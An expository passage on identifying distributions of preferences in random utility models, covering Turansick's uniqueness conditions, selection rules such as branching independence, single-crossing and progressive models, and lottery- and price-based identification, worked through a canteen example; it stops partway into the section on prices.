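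Uniqueness therefore requires some tastes to be completely absent, so a few unusual people can destroy it. Suppose 59 percent of diners have abcd, 40 percent have bcda and 1 percent have badc. The table now fails Turansick's test, because abcd and badc can exchange ends. But they can exchange at most one percentage point, so the share with abcd must lie between 58 and 59 percent. A data set can thus fail the test even when the ambiguity is too small to matter.

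### Incomplete data

The three theorems assume that the researcher has observed choices from every menu. An earlier version of Turansick's paper also gives a condition under which a smaller collection of menus is enough. The researcher must observe the full menu, and calculates the Block–Marschak weights downwards from it as before, setting the weights at unobserved menus to zero. Whenever the weight for removing x from an observed menu A is positive, the researcher must also have observed A without x. Turansick calls a collection that meets these requirements a covering.

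If the observed choices fit a random utility model and the menus form a covering, only one way of filling in the rest of the table also fits the model. No weight flows into an unobserved menu, so none can flow out of it, and counting its weights as zero was correct. The researcher therefore knows every weight in the flow diagram and can calculate the missing choice probabilities from them. All three theorems apply to the completed table.

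For the population with orders abcd and bcda, five of the eleven menus are enough to determine the other six and the distribution. From the full menu, 60 percent choose a and 40 percent choose b, so the researcher needs {b, c, d} and {a, c, d}. From {b, c, d}, everybody chooses b. Subtracting the 0.4 from the full menu gives a weight of 0.6 for removing b, so the researcher needs {c, d}. From {a, c, d}, 60 percent choose a, as they did from the full menu, and 40 percent choose c, so the researcher needs {a, d}. The remaining menus on the two paths contain only one option, so the researcher doesn't have to observe them.

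In the original canteen, four menus are enough to complete the table: the full menu, {b, c, d}, {a, c, d} and {c, d}. The completed table still has many explanations, so these menus do not determine the distribution.

How much work this saves depends on people's tastes. If every Block–Marschak polynomial is positive, the researcher must observe every menu. When there are more than two options, studies that use only pairs can never satisfy the covering condition, because they leave out the full menu. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so such a study may still identify the distribution of preferences, as it does when everybody makes the same choice from each pair. The later version of the paper omits the result on coverings and leaves the case of limited menus as an open problem.

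### Selecting one explanation

Another response is to accept that a table has many explanations and adopt a rule for selecting one. Suleymanov (2024), in *Branching-independent random utility model*, selects a distribution that is branching-independent. This means that, for any k, among people who have the same k options in their top k places, the ranking of those options is statistically independent of the ranking of the rest.

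In the canteen, everyone ranks a and b in the top two places, so this rule selects the explanation in which taste in hot dishes is independent of taste in salads. The order abcd then has weight 0.36, abdc and bacd have 0.24 each, and badc has 0.16.

Suleymanov proves that every table that fits some random utility model fits exactly one branching-independent distribution. The flow diagram shows why. Independence means that the weight leaving a node divides among the outgoing edges in the same proportions, whichever edge it came in by. If we think of the node as a road junction, the cars from the north and the cars from the west are equally likely to turn east. The diagram gives the total on each outgoing edge, so it determines these proportions. Write Q(A) for the total weight leaving A, and let A₁ be the full set, A₂ the set without the best option, and so on. The weight of the order x₁x₂…xₙ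 is then

[q(x₁, A₁)/Q(A₁)] × [q(x₂, A₂)/Q(A₂)] × … × [q(xₙ, Aₙ)/Q(Aₙ)],

or zero if the path passes through a node with no weight.

Selecting a distribution this way adds no information about people's preferences. Every table that fits a random utility model also fits a branching-independent one, so a good fit is not evidence that tastes are independent. The selected distribution is reliable for anything that is the same in every explanation, such as choice probabilities or the share of people who rank c third. If the table has only one explanation, the rule selects it, giving abcd and bcda weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

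On other questions, the answer depends on the selection rule. If the canteen's diners are really in two camps, with orders abcd and badc, the selected distribution still assigns the order abdc to 24 percent of them, although no diner has it. A manager who wants to know how many diners would lose both their favorite hot dish and their favorite salad if a and c disappeared would get 36 percent, although the data allow anything from 20 to 60 percent. To check whether tastes are independent, the manager could record the same diners' choices on a day with only hot dishes and a day with only salads, and see whether 36 percent choose a and then c.

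The selected distribution can also change when the researcher studies more options. With the fifth dish e on the menu, the only explanation of the two-camp data is that 60 percent rank the dishes eabcd and 40 percent rank them badce. If we ignore e, we get 60 percent with abcd and 40 percent with badc. But if the researcher had never included e, the rule would have selected four groups instead of two, even though people's tastes were the same.

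Other rules select different distributions. Caradonna and Turansick propose one that depends on the analyst's ranking of the options, for example by cost. It requires that the preference orders in the distribution can be arranged in a sequence that meets one condition. Whenever two orders have the same set of options in their top k places (including k = 0), the next option in the order later in the sequence must be the same as the next option in the earlier one, or higher in the analyst's ranking. They prove that if a random utility model can explain a table, exactly one such distribution fits it. In the canteen, if the analyst ranks the dishes a, b, c, d, this rule selects the two camps abcd and badc. If the analyst swaps c and d in the ranking, it selects the three groups abcd, abdc and bacd, with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. These two distributions explain the same choices but are at opposite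 ends of the range of explanations.

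## Restricting which preferences may occur together

An analyst can assume from the start that some preferences never occur in the same population, rather than use a selection rule to pick one explanation after finding that a table has several. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017) do this in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* by assuming that people differ along a single dimension, such as caution.

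### Preferences along one dimension

Suppose people choose among three lotteries. Lottery s pays $40 for certain, m pays $30 or $60 with equal probability, and r pays $10 or $100 with equal probability. The riskier lotteries pay more on average ($45 for m and $55 for r). Economists often measure caution by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff and higher for more cautious people. In the standard version of expected utility theory that uses this coefficient, its value determines how a person ranks the three lotteries.

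| Coefficient of risk aversion | Preference order |
|---|---|
| above 2 | smr |
| 0.64 to 2 | msr |
| 0.48 to 0.64 | mrs |
| below 0.48 | rms |

As caution falls, each pair of lotteries switches places once, and the riskier lottery always moves up. Nobody has the order srm or rsm.

In the general definition, the analyst first supplies an order of the options, called the given order. Here it is s, m, r, from safest to riskiest. A set of preference orders is single-crossing if we can arrange them in a sequence along which the ranking of each pair of options switches at most once, from agreeing with the given order to disagreeing with it. A single-crossing random utility model is a distribution over such a set. The analyst has to specify only the order of the options, not which preference orders people hold.

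*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) uses the same idea in an experiment with lotteries, where preferences with constant relative or constant absolute risk aversion are single-crossing. The assumption is less plausible if people also differ in something unrelated to risk aversion, such as how much they distrust a lottery with a $100 prize.

### Monotonicity and Centrality

Apesteguia and colleagues prove that a table of choice frequencies fits the model exactly when it satisfies two conditions. One is Regularity, which they call Monotonicity. The other, Centrality, applies to any three options x, y and z that appear in that sequence in the given order. If at least some people choose y from {x, y, z}, then

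p(x, {x, y}) = p(x, {x, y, z}) and p(z, {y, z}) = p(z, {x, y, z}).

When an extreme option is removed, everyone who had chosen it moves to the middle option. If 30 percent choose s, 50 percent choose m and 20 percent choose r from the three lotteries, then without r, 30 percent must choose s and 70 percent must choose m.

To see why single crossing implies this, take a preference order in the line that puts y first among the three. Any order that ranks x above y must come earlier in the line, because x and y switch only once. The order we started with also ranks y above z, so every earlier order does too. Therefore everyone who prefers x to y has the ranking x, y, z, and chooses x whether or not z is available. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone who prefers z to y also prefers y to x.

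The condition that some people choose y is necessary. If half the population had the order srm and half had rsm, the orders would still be single-crossing. But nobody would choose m from the full menu, and removing r would raise the share choosing s from one half to 1.

Centrality rules out many tables that fit a random utility model. In the opening table for a, b and c, adding c to the menu {a, b} lowers the share choosing a from 0.55 to 0.40, so b cannot be the middle option. Similar comparisons rule out a and c as the middle option, so the table fails centrality under every order of the options. That table requires all six preference orders, whereas a single-crossing set for three options contains at most four. Chambers and Turansick note that the maximum for n options is n(n − 1)/2 + 1, because each step along the line must reverse at least one new pair. With four options, the maximum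 is seven of the 24 orders.

### Recovering the distribution

If the model is correct, choices from pairs are enough to find the distribution. We can line up the population at positions from 0 to 1, starting with the people whose preferences are closest to the given order. If x comes before y in that order, the people who prefer x to y stand together at the front. Their share is p(x, {x, y}), so the preference between x and y switches at that position.

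The procedure is therefore:

1. Start with the given order, but reverse any pair in which nobody chooses the earlier option.
2. Sort the probabilities p(x, {x, y}) from lowest to highest.
3. Move along the line and reverse each pair on reaching its probability. The weight of each preference order is the distance to the next reversal.

Suppose 30 percent of people choose s over m, 60 percent choose s over r, and 80 percent choose m over r.

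| Position in line | Pair reversed at the start | Preference order | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | – | smr | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | s and m | msr | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | s and r | mrs | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | m and r | rms | 0.2 |

This also proves that the distribution is unique. In any single-crossing distribution that fits the data, the person at position t prefers x to y exactly when t is at most p(x, {x, y}). The choice frequencies determine how the person at each position ranks every pair. Two distributions that fit the same data under the same order therefore assign the same preferences to every position, so they are the same distribution.

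If the table did not come from a single-crossing model, the procedure could give someone cyclic preferences, or it could fit the choice probabilities for pairs but not for larger menus. Regularity and Centrality together rule out both failures. For x, y and z in the given order, there are no cycles as long as p(x, {x, z}) lies between p(x, {x, y}) and p(y, {y, z}), which the two conditions guarantee.

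For a larger menu A, the reconstructed population chooses x with probability

min p(x, {x, z}) − max p(w, {w, x}),

or zero if this is negative. Here w ranges over the options in A that come before x, and z over those that come after it. (If there is no z, the first term is 1, and if there is no w, the second is 0.) By Regularity, people cannot choose x more often from A than from {w, x, z}. By Centrality, its probability in {w, x, z} is either zero or p(x, {x, z}) − p(w, {w, x}). So no option's observed probability exceeds its reconstructed one. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be equal.

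Without the single-crossing assumption, choices from pairs do not identify the distribution even for three options. When every pair splits evenly, as in the earlier example, the procedure returns half abc and half cba if the given order is a, b, c, but half bac and half cab if it is b, a, c. Data from the full menu would distinguish these two distributions. With four options, even a complete table may not reveal which order is correct.

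### The canteen under two given orders

In the canteen, 60 percent of diners choose the hot dish a over b, 60 percent choose the salad c over d, and everybody prefers either hot dish to either salad. Suppose the dishes from most to least expensive are a, b, c, d, and the manager thinks diners differ only in how willing they are to pay for quality. The procedure starts with the preference abcd. Diners disagree about two pairs, a over b and c over d. Both have probability 0.6, so they reverse together, which gives 60 percent of diners the preference abcd and the other 40 percent badc.

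Now suppose the manager thinks the relevant difference is appetite, and the dishes from most to least filling are a, b, d, c. The procedure starts with abdc. The share choosing d over c is 0.4, so that pair reverses at 0.4, which gives abcd. Then a and b reverse at 0.6, which gives bacd.

| Given order | abcd | abdc | bacd | badc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a, b, d, c | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

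Each answer is the only one possible under its order, and both match the canteen's table exactly. But the share of diners who prefer both a to b and c to d is 60 percent in the first answer and 20 percent in the second. These are the highest and lowest shares that the data allow.

The manager cannot use the table to decide between them, because all 24 possible given orders fit it and half of them lead to each answer. The answer depends only on whether a is on the same side of b in the given order as c is of d, that is, on whether the people who prefer a to b are assumed to be the ones who prefer c to d. The choice frequencies do not show whether they are.

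Turansick explains that, in the flow diagram, single crossing determines how the weight entering a node divides among the edges leaving it. In Fishburn's version of the example, the two given orders lead to his two populations.

The procedure also never returns the canteen's intermediate explanations, such as the one in which tastes in hot dishes and salads are independent. Caradonna and Turansick prove that a single-crossing distribution is an extreme point of the set of explanations, meaning it is not an average of two others. If tastes are independent, both of the manager's theories give the wrong answer.

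For three options, the assumption can only restrict the choice frequencies, since the distribution was unique even without it. In the canteen, it rules out nothing that the manager has observed and only narrows the possible explanations to one.

### Single-peaked and single-dipped preferences

Researchers often place political parties on a line from left to right and assume that each voter likes parties less the further they are to either side of the voter's favorite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Of any three parties, the middle one is then never a voter's last choice. If preferences are instead single-dipped, the middle option of any three is never the first choice. People might have such preferences about where to put a noisy facility along a road, if each wants it as far as possible from their own home.

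Apesteguia and colleagues show that their model includes the random utility models based on either kind of preference, even though a set of single-peaked orders does not have to be single-crossing. For example, if four parties are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, voters who prefer the two central parties could have any of the orders 2314, 2341, 3214 and 3241, which have the same structure as the canteen's four orders.

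This is because the two models can produce the same choice frequencies as long as all preferences are single-peaked. Among three parties, someone who prefers the left one to the middle one must rank the right one last. The left party's share is therefore the same whether or not the right one is available, and likewise the right party's share doesn't depend on whether the left one is available. Centrality requires this only when somebody chooses the middle option, so it is satisfied. Regularity holds for all random utility models, so both conditions are met and some single-crossing distribution must fit the data. With single-dipped preferences, nobody chooses the middle of three options, so Centrality holds trivially and the same conclusion follows.

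Suppose half the voters have the order 2341 and half have 3214. The single-crossing procedure, with the parties in their left–right order, instead returns half 2314 and half 3241. It pairs a preference for the centre-left over the centre-right with a preference for the far left over the far right. Voters' preferences may often be paired this way, but single-peakedness doesn't imply that they are.

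Single-peakedness can contribute little to identification, as the canteen example shows. If the dishes lie on a line c, a, b, d, say from mildest to spiciest, all four orders that can occur are single-peaked, so every explanation of the table remains possible. Single-peakedness restricts which tables can occur, and also assuming single crossing selects an explanation.

### Comparing two populations

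Single crossing also lets us compare populations type by type. Suppose that in a second city, 20 percent choose s over m, 40 percent choose s over r, and 70 percent choose m over r. The procedure gives weights of 0.2 to smr, 0.2 to msr, 0.3 to mrs and 0.3 to rms. If we line up the people in each city from most to least cautious, the person at any position in the first city is at least as cautious as the person at the same position in the second. For example, the person at the midpoint has the order msr in the first city and mrs in the second.

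One population's choices stochastically dominate another's if, for every menu and every option x in it, at least as large a share of the first population as of the second chooses x or an option before it in the given order. Apesteguia and colleagues prove in general that this holds exactly when, from every menu, the person at each position in the first line chooses the same option as their counterpart in the second line or an earlier one.

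Under the model, comparing choices from pairs is enough. Suppose that whenever x comes before y in the given order, p(x, {x, y}) is at least as high in the first population as in the second. Then each person in the first line prefers x to y whenever their counterpart does, so their choice from a larger menu is never further down the order than their counterpart's.

The data show how choice frequencies differ between two populations, but conclusions about how the individuals differ depend on single crossing. Without it, populations with identical choice frequencies may have different distributions of preferences, as in Fishburn's example.

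### Types without preference orders

Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu (2021), in *Progressive Random Choice*, still arrange types in a line but allow people to choose irrationally. A type is now any rule that picks one option from each menu. A set of types is progressive if they can be lined up so that, from every menu, each type picks either the same option as the type before it or one that comes later in the given order of options. When every type has a preference order, this is the same as single crossing.

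Every table of choice frequencies, even one that violates Regularity, has exactly one progressive explanation. To find it, we again give people positions from 0 to 1. From each menu, the people at the front choose the option that comes first in the given order, the next group chooses the second option, and so on. The size of each group equals the share of the option it chooses. A new type begins wherever the choice changes in at least one menu.

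For the table of a, b and c that no single-crossing model fits, the given order a, b, c leads to five types.

| Position | {a, b, c} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} | Preference order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.40 | a | a | a | b | abc |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | b | a | a | b | none |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | b | b | a | c | none |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | b | b | c | c | none |
| 0.65 to 1 | c | b | c | c | cba |

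A quarter of this population is irrational, yet the same table also fits a random utility model with six preference orders, and that distribution is the only possible one if everyone is rational. The uniqueness of the progressive explanation is therefore no reason to believe that the irrational types exist. Since every table has a progressive explanation, no data on choice frequencies could count against this kind of explanation.

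The approach is more informative when there is independent evidence for the line. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu consider people who rank restaurant dishes the same way by healthiness but differ in willpower. Someone with more willpower chooses at least as healthy a dish from every menu as someone with less, although both may give in to temptation on long menus and resist it on short ones. They also re-examined an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti on choices among four payment schedules, which let them observe the types directly. The types that made up at least 3 percent of the data were progressive.

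A further assumption about the types, called "less-is-more", requires that when a menu shrinks but a person's previous choice is still available, the person chooses that option or one earlier in the given order. A table has a progressive explanation with such types exactly when it satisfies a condition that resembles Regularity but applies to groups of options. The condition requires that if people sometimes choose x from a menu, the share choosing x or anything before it must not fall when the menu shrinks to one that still contains x.

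The table above satisfies Regularity but fails this test. From the full menu, 65 percent choose a or b, but only 55 percent choose b when a is removed. The types between 0.55 and 0.65 cause the failure, because they choose b from the full menu but c from {b, c}.

An analyst may consider only some types possible. Economists call this set of types self-progressive if the progressive explanation of every mixture of its members uses only types in the set. To check this, we can take any two types in the set and build two new ones. From every menu, one new type makes whichever of the two original choices is earlier in the given order, and the other makes the later choice. If both new types belong to the set for every pair we start with, the set is self-progressive.

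The set of all preference orders fails. With the given order a, b, c, combining cab and bca produces a type that chooses b from the full menu but a from the menu of a and b. The set of all single-peaked orders on a given line passes, because any mixture of them also has a single-crossing explanation that uses only single-peaked orders. Combining orders can also reproduce the ambiguity in the canteen example. With the given order a, b, d, c, combining abcd and badc produces abdc and bacd, the other two orders in Fishburn's example.

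Caradonna and Turansick developed a selection rule, swap progressivity, to avoid irrational types without giving up the given order. When a single-crossing distribution fits the table, the rule selects it. For the table of a, b and c, which no single-crossing distribution fits, it returns the six orders. The rule works for every table that fits a random utility model, so unlike single crossing, it places no further restriction on behaviour.

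### Specifying the types in advance

Most of these results use choices from every menu, or at least from every pair of options. Researchers often have only a few menus, some with no options in common, so they may be unable to test conditions that compare choices from a menu with choices from a subset of it. Apesteguia and Ballester (2023), in *Random Utility Models with Ordered Types and Domains*, address this by requiring the analyst to specify the possible types as well as their order. For example, the types could be expected-utility maximizers with different coefficients of risk aversion.

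The condition that replaces Regularity and Centrality compares any two menus. Suppose that every type who would choose an option in B from the first menu would also choose an option in B′ from the second. Then the share of people who choose an option in B cannot exceed the share who choose an option in B′. In the lottery example, only people with a coefficient above 2 choose s over m, whereas everyone with a coefficient above 0.48 chooses m over r. If 50 percent chose s over m but only 40 percent chose m over r, no distribution of risk aversion could account for both. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary when, in each menu, the types who choose each option form an unbroken stretch of the line.

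The data determine the distribution only at the types where a choice changes. If 30 percent choose s over m and 80 percent choose m over r, then 30 percent have coefficients above 2 and 50 percent have coefficients between 0.48 and 2. To learn how many of that middle group have coefficients above 0.64, the researcher has to offer a choice between s and r. The researcher cannot tell from any of these menus whether a person's coefficient is 3 or 30. An experimenter can therefore choose menus that separate the types of most interest.

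Observed frequencies will rarely satisfy the condition exactly, because of sampling error. Apesteguia and Ballester measure how much the distribution of types would have to change from menu to menu to fit the data. If the model is correct, estimates that minimize this change converge to the true distribution as the number of observations grows. Apesteguia and Ballester also provide a statistical test and an extension that allows for mistakes, since otherwise a single choice that no type would make is enough to reject the model.

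### Which sets of preference orders work

An analyst could also list the permitted preference orders without arranging the options or the people in a line. Chambers and Turansick's limit is the maximum length of a list that guarantees a unique explanation, but it doesn't determine which lists do. To build one that does, Chambers and Turansick start with any preference order and add another only if its path in the flow diagram has an edge that no earlier path uses. The longest lists built this way reach the limit.

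We recover the weights by working backwards from the last order added. Its path has an edge that no other order's path uses, so the weight of that edge is the weight of the order. We then subtract this weight from the other edges on the path and repeat the step with the order added before it.

Every single-crossing set has this property. Suppose the first order in the line ranks x above y and the second ranks y above x. All later orders also rank y above x, so only the first order's path has an edge that removes x while y is still available. That edge gives the first order's weight, and we can repeat the argument for the remaining orders.

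The method also works for some sets of preferences that no arrangement on a line makes single-crossing. One example consists of abcdfe, abdcef and bacdef. Each reverses one pair (e and f, c and d, or a and b) that the other two rank alphabetically, so whichever preference is in the middle, its pair would switch and then switch back. But because only that preference reverses its pair, the choice frequencies directly show how common each preference is.

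Some lists of orders guarantee a unique explanation even though no edge belongs to only one order's path. Chambers and Turansick construct such a list with eight orders of eight options, in which each edge on a path is shared by exactly two orders. The diagram gives the combined weight of each pair among three of the orders. These three sums determine the three individual weights, and the other five follow by subtraction.

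Caradonna and Turansick give a condition that covers all cases. A list guarantees uniqueness exactly when no collection of its orders, with repeats allowed, can be turned into a different collection from the same list by swapping the ends of orders that have the same top options. Equivalently, one can write the choices under each order as a row of zeros and ones and check by computer that no row is a weighted sum of the others, where the weights may be negative.

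The canteen's four orders fail, because abcd and badc can swap their last two items to become abdc and bacd. Any three of them pass, but the resulting distribution depends on which three the analyst permits. Without abdc or without bacd, the only distribution that fits the data is 60 percent abcd and 40 percent badc. Without badc, it is 20 percent abcd and 40 percent each of abdc and bacd. Without abcd, no distribution fits, because at least 20 percent of the diners must have that order. The analyst can therefore use the data to reject one of these four lists of three orders, but not to choose among the other three lists.

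## Identification from lotteries, prices and richer data

So far the options have been only labels, and an analyst who wanted a unique explanation had to rule out some preference orders. But options often have more structure. They may be lotteries, which an experimenter can mix, or goods whose prices a seller can change. If people's preferences respect this structure, a single choice can reveal two comparisons.

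The canteen's table shows only that between 20 and 60 percent of diners prefer both the hot dish a to b and the salad c to d. Suppose the manager announces that a coin toss will decide whether tomorrow's menu is {a, b} or {c, d}, and asks each diner to choose a dish now for each case. There are four possible plans, such as "a if heads, c if tails". Diners who follow expected utility theory value a plan at the average utility of its two dishes, so they choose the hot dish and the salad they prefer. The share who choose a and c is therefore the share who prefer both a to b and c to d.

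### Random expected utility

Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) developed the general model in *Random Expected Utility*. The options are lotteries over a finite set of prizes. Each person has a utility for every prize and chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The model is a distribution over these utilities. Choice frequencies from menus of lotteries determine a unique distribution over expected-utility preferences. From it, the analyst learns both the share of people with each ranking of the prizes and how much risk they would take to get a better prize.

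Gul and Pesendorfer also found the conditions under which choice frequencies fit the model. Besides Regularity and a continuity condition, there are two that concern mixtures:

- Nobody chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu, since one of those others is always at least as good.
- Mixing every lottery on a menu with the same extra lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is a version of the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

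Their main analysis assumes that ties have probability zero, and the *Supplement to “Random Expected Utility”* (2006) adds tie-breaking rules for other cases.

Lin gives a short proof of uniqueness for monetary prizes. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, and everybody prefers more money to less. Rescaling utilities does not change expected-utility preferences, so we can set the utility of $0 to 0 and that of $100 to 1. A preference is then a single number u, the utility of $50. Someone with u = 0.5 cares only about the average payoff, and someone with a higher u is more cautious.

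In an invented example, lottery p pays $0, $50 and $100 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Lottery q raises the probability of $50 by 0.1, taking 0.1 × t from the probability of $100 and the rest from that of $0. If u is a person's utility from $50, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, switching from p to q changes expected utility by 0.1 × (u − t). People with u below t therefore choose p, so the experimenter can find the distribution of u by varying t and recording the share of people who choose p.

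| t | Probabilities of $0, $50 and $100 in q | Share choosing p over q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24, 0.50, 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.26, 0.50, 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.28, 0.50, 0.22 | 0.85 |

Here 10 percent of people have u below 0.4, 35 percent between 0.4 and 0.6, 40 percent between 0.6 and 0.8, and 15 percent above 0.8. More values of t would show how u is distributed within each range.

With four prizes, say $0, $30, $60 and $100, each person has two unknown utilities, and different populations might again make the same choices, as in the canteen. Suppose half of one population has utilities of 0.4 for $30 and 0.8 for $60, while the other half has 0.6 and 0.9. In a second population, half have 0.4 and 0.9, and half have 0.6 and 0.8. When two lotteries differ in the probability of only one of the two middle prizes, both populations choose in the same proportions. But other choices can depend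 on the sum of the two utilities, which is 1.2 or 1.5 in the first population and 1.3 or 1.4 in the second. Let lottery p give each prize with probability 0.25, and let lottery q give them with probabilities 0.175, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.125. A person prefers p exactly when the sum is below 1.25, so half of the first population chooses p and nobody in the second does.

The general proof uses all such comparisons. Let the prizes be x₀ to x_N, from worst to best, with utilities u₀ = 0 and u_N = 1. Choose a lottery p that gives every prize positive probability, so that small changes in any direction still produce a lottery. For any numbers r₁, …, r_{N−1} and t, let q add εrₙ to the probability of each middle prize xₙ and subtract εt from that of the best prize, where ε is small and the worst prize absorbs the difference. Then

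p is better than q exactly when r₁u₁ + … + r_{N−1}u_{N−1} < t.

As t varies, the share choosing p gives the whole distribution of that weighted sum. The experimenter can find this distribution for every set of weights. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums of a set of variables determine their joint distribution, so only one distribution of utilities can explain the data.

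This proof uses only choices between one fixed lottery p and others close to it. Pairs are enough because everybody agrees on the best and worst prizes. Without that agreement, half the population might have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, and then choices from every pair of lotteries would split evenly (apart from ties) whatever those tastes were. Lin (2020) notes in *Random Non-Expected Utility* that menus of three lotteries near p are enough when people don't agree on the best and worst prizes.

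### Departures from expected utility

People often violate the independence axiom. In one version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second choice offers the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four, so expected utility theory implies that anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first should also prefer it in the second.

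Lin asks whether uniqueness still holds in theories that allow such behaviour. All the results in the following table assume that people prefer more money to less.

| Class of preferences | Difference from expected utility | Is the distribution unique within the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment aversion | One extra number for sensitivity to disappointment | Yes |
| Weighted expected utility | A weight for each prize as well as a utility | With three prizes, yes; with four or more, no |
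| Betweenness | Only requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them | No |

We can plot lotteries over three prizes as points in a triangle, with one prize at each corner. Under expected utility, lotteries that a person finds equally good lie on a straight line, and all these indifference lines are parallel. Under betweenness preferences, which Eddie Dekel introduced in 1986, the lines are still straight but need not be parallel.

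The comparisons used in the proof still identify how the slope of the indifference line through any lottery varies across people. Under expected utility, a person's slope is the same everywhere, so one starting lottery is enough. Under betweenness, a person's slope can differ between lotteries, so the experimenter can find the distribution of slopes at each lottery without learning which slopes belong to the same person.

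Lin's counterexample turns this into two populations with identical choice frequencies. Suppose everyone is indifferent between $50 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $100. The line through these two lotteries divides the triangle into an upper part, where every lottery is better than $50 for certain, and a lower part, where every lottery is worse. In the first population, half the people have indifference lines that fan out from a point on one side of the triangle, and the other half have lines that fan out from a point on the other side. The second population is the same, except that the two halves swap their indifference lines in the lower part.

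The 2020 paper supplies utilities that make this concrete. Consider one menu from each part of the triangle.

| | Upper menu: even chance of $50 or $100, against a 75% chance of $100 | Lower menu: even chance of $0 or $50, against a 25% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| First population, one half | even chance | 25% chance of $100 |
| First population, other half | 75% chance of $100 | even chance |
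| Second population, one half | even chance | even chance |
| Second population, other half | 75% chance of $100 | 25% chance of $100 |

In both populations, choices from each menu split evenly. Half of the second population chooses the even chance from both menus, but nobody in the first does. Larger menus don't help tell the populations apart, because nobody chooses a lottery from the lower part when the menu includes one from the upper part. The upper and lower lotteries correspond to the canteen's hot dishes and salads.

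The coin toss that worked in the canteen example does not work here. If a fair coin decides which of the two menus applies, each of the four possible plans gives an equal overall chance of $0 and $100, so everyone in both populations is indifferent among the plans. More generally, a person who violates independence evaluates the plan as a single lottery, and their best plan may not combine their favorites from the separate menus.

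### Why some theories escape the counterexample

Under weighted expected utility, which Chew Soo Hong proposed in 1983, the value of a lottery is

Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x),

where p(x) is the probability of prize x, u(x) is its utility and w(x) is its weight. If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. With three prizes, all of a person's indifference lines would meet at one point outside the triangle if we extended them (unless they are parallel). The first population in the counterexample fits this description. The second does not, because after the swap, a person's upper lines meet at one point and their lower lines meet at another.

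This also suggests how to prove uniqueness with three prizes. Two lines determine the point where they meet, so the slopes a and b of a person's lines through the best and worst prizes determine the person's preference. The line through a lottery that gives the best prize with probability λ and the worst otherwise has slope λa + (1 − λ)b. Choices near these lotteries reveal the distribution of this average for every λ from 0 to 1. Since a and b are bounded, these distributions determine their joint distribution.

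With four prizes, the indifference lines become planes, and a preference has four numbers instead of two. At any lottery, the person's plane combines the numbers for the best and worst prizes in the same proportion for both middle prizes. The experimenter therefore cannot find the distribution of every weighted sum of the four numbers, and the proof fails. Lin constructs a change in the distribution of tastes that leaves every choice probability the same. The 2020 paper, which covered only three prizes, recommended weighted utility to modellers who wanted a unique distribution. That advice does not extend to experiments with more prizes.

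Even with three prizes, the result depends on everyone preferring more money. Lin shows in the 2020 paper that without this assumption, we can draw a circle around the triangle, spread people's meeting points evenly along it, and let preference increase clockwise for half the people at each point and anticlockwise for the rest. The probability of choosing p from {p, q, r} is then ½(1 − α/180), where α is the angle in degrees between the lines from p to q and from p to r. An even spread of expected-utility preferences gives the same probability. The size of the circle doesn't matter, so many distributions of weighted utility fit the same choices. These populations contain no expected-utility maximizers, yet their choices satisfy all of Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions because individual violations in different directions cancel out, as with the canteen's irrational diners.

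Disappointment aversion, a theory that Faruk Gul published in 1991, adds one number β to expected utility. A person compares each prize with the value v of the lottery as a whole, and discounts the prizes that exceed it. The value v solves

v = Σ p(x)φ(x),

where φ(x) is u(x) for prizes with utility up to v, and (u(x) + βv)/(1 + β) for better ones. For an even chance of $0 or $100, someone with β = 0 has v = 1/2, as in expected utility. With β = 1, the equation is v = ½ × (1 + v)/2, so v = 1/3.

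Lin uses lotteries over the best two prizes to identify the distribution of u and β. With the same three prizes as before, suppose we take a small chance of $50 away from a lottery and divide it between $100 and $0. A person's break-even odds are the ratio of the chance moved to $100 to the chance moved to $0 at which the person is indifferent to the change. When the lottery is close to $100 for certain, these odds are u/(1 − u). When it is close to $50 for certain, they are (1 + β) times as high, because $100 is now better than the lottery's value and the person discounts it.

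A person with u = 0.6 and β = 1 has break-even odds of 1.5 near $100 and 3 near $50. A person with u = 0.75 and β = 0 has odds of 3 near both amounts. If the starting lottery pays $100 with probability a and $50 otherwise, a person's odds are the weighted average of these two values, with weight a on the odds near $100. The first person's odds are 2.25 at a = 0.5. Choice data identify the distribution of this average for every a, which determines the joint distribution of the two odds and therefore of u and β. Lin proves the result for any number of prizes.

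### Prices

Prices can identify the distribution of preferences, as probabilities can. *Random Quasi-Linear Utility* (Yang and Kopylov 2023) assumes that each person has a reservation value for every good, and that the utility of buying a good is that value minus its price. With the value of good 0 set to zero, the distribution of reservation values across people is unique, and a simple formula gives it.

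Suppose diners can bring a free packed lunch instead of buying the hot dish a or the salad c. A diner's reservation value for a dish is the most they would pay to have it instead of the packed lunch. If a costs $5 and c costs $4, the diners who eat the packed lunch are those whose reservation values are at most $5 for a and at most $4 for c. (Yang and Kopylov break ties in favor of the good with the lowest number, here the packed lunch.) A diner who chooses the packed lunch therefore reveals upper limits on both reservation values at once.

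| Price of a | Price of c | Share eating the packed lunch |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4 | 0.70 |
| $3 | $4 | 0.40 |
| $5 | $2 | 0.35 |
| $3 | $2 | 0.25 |

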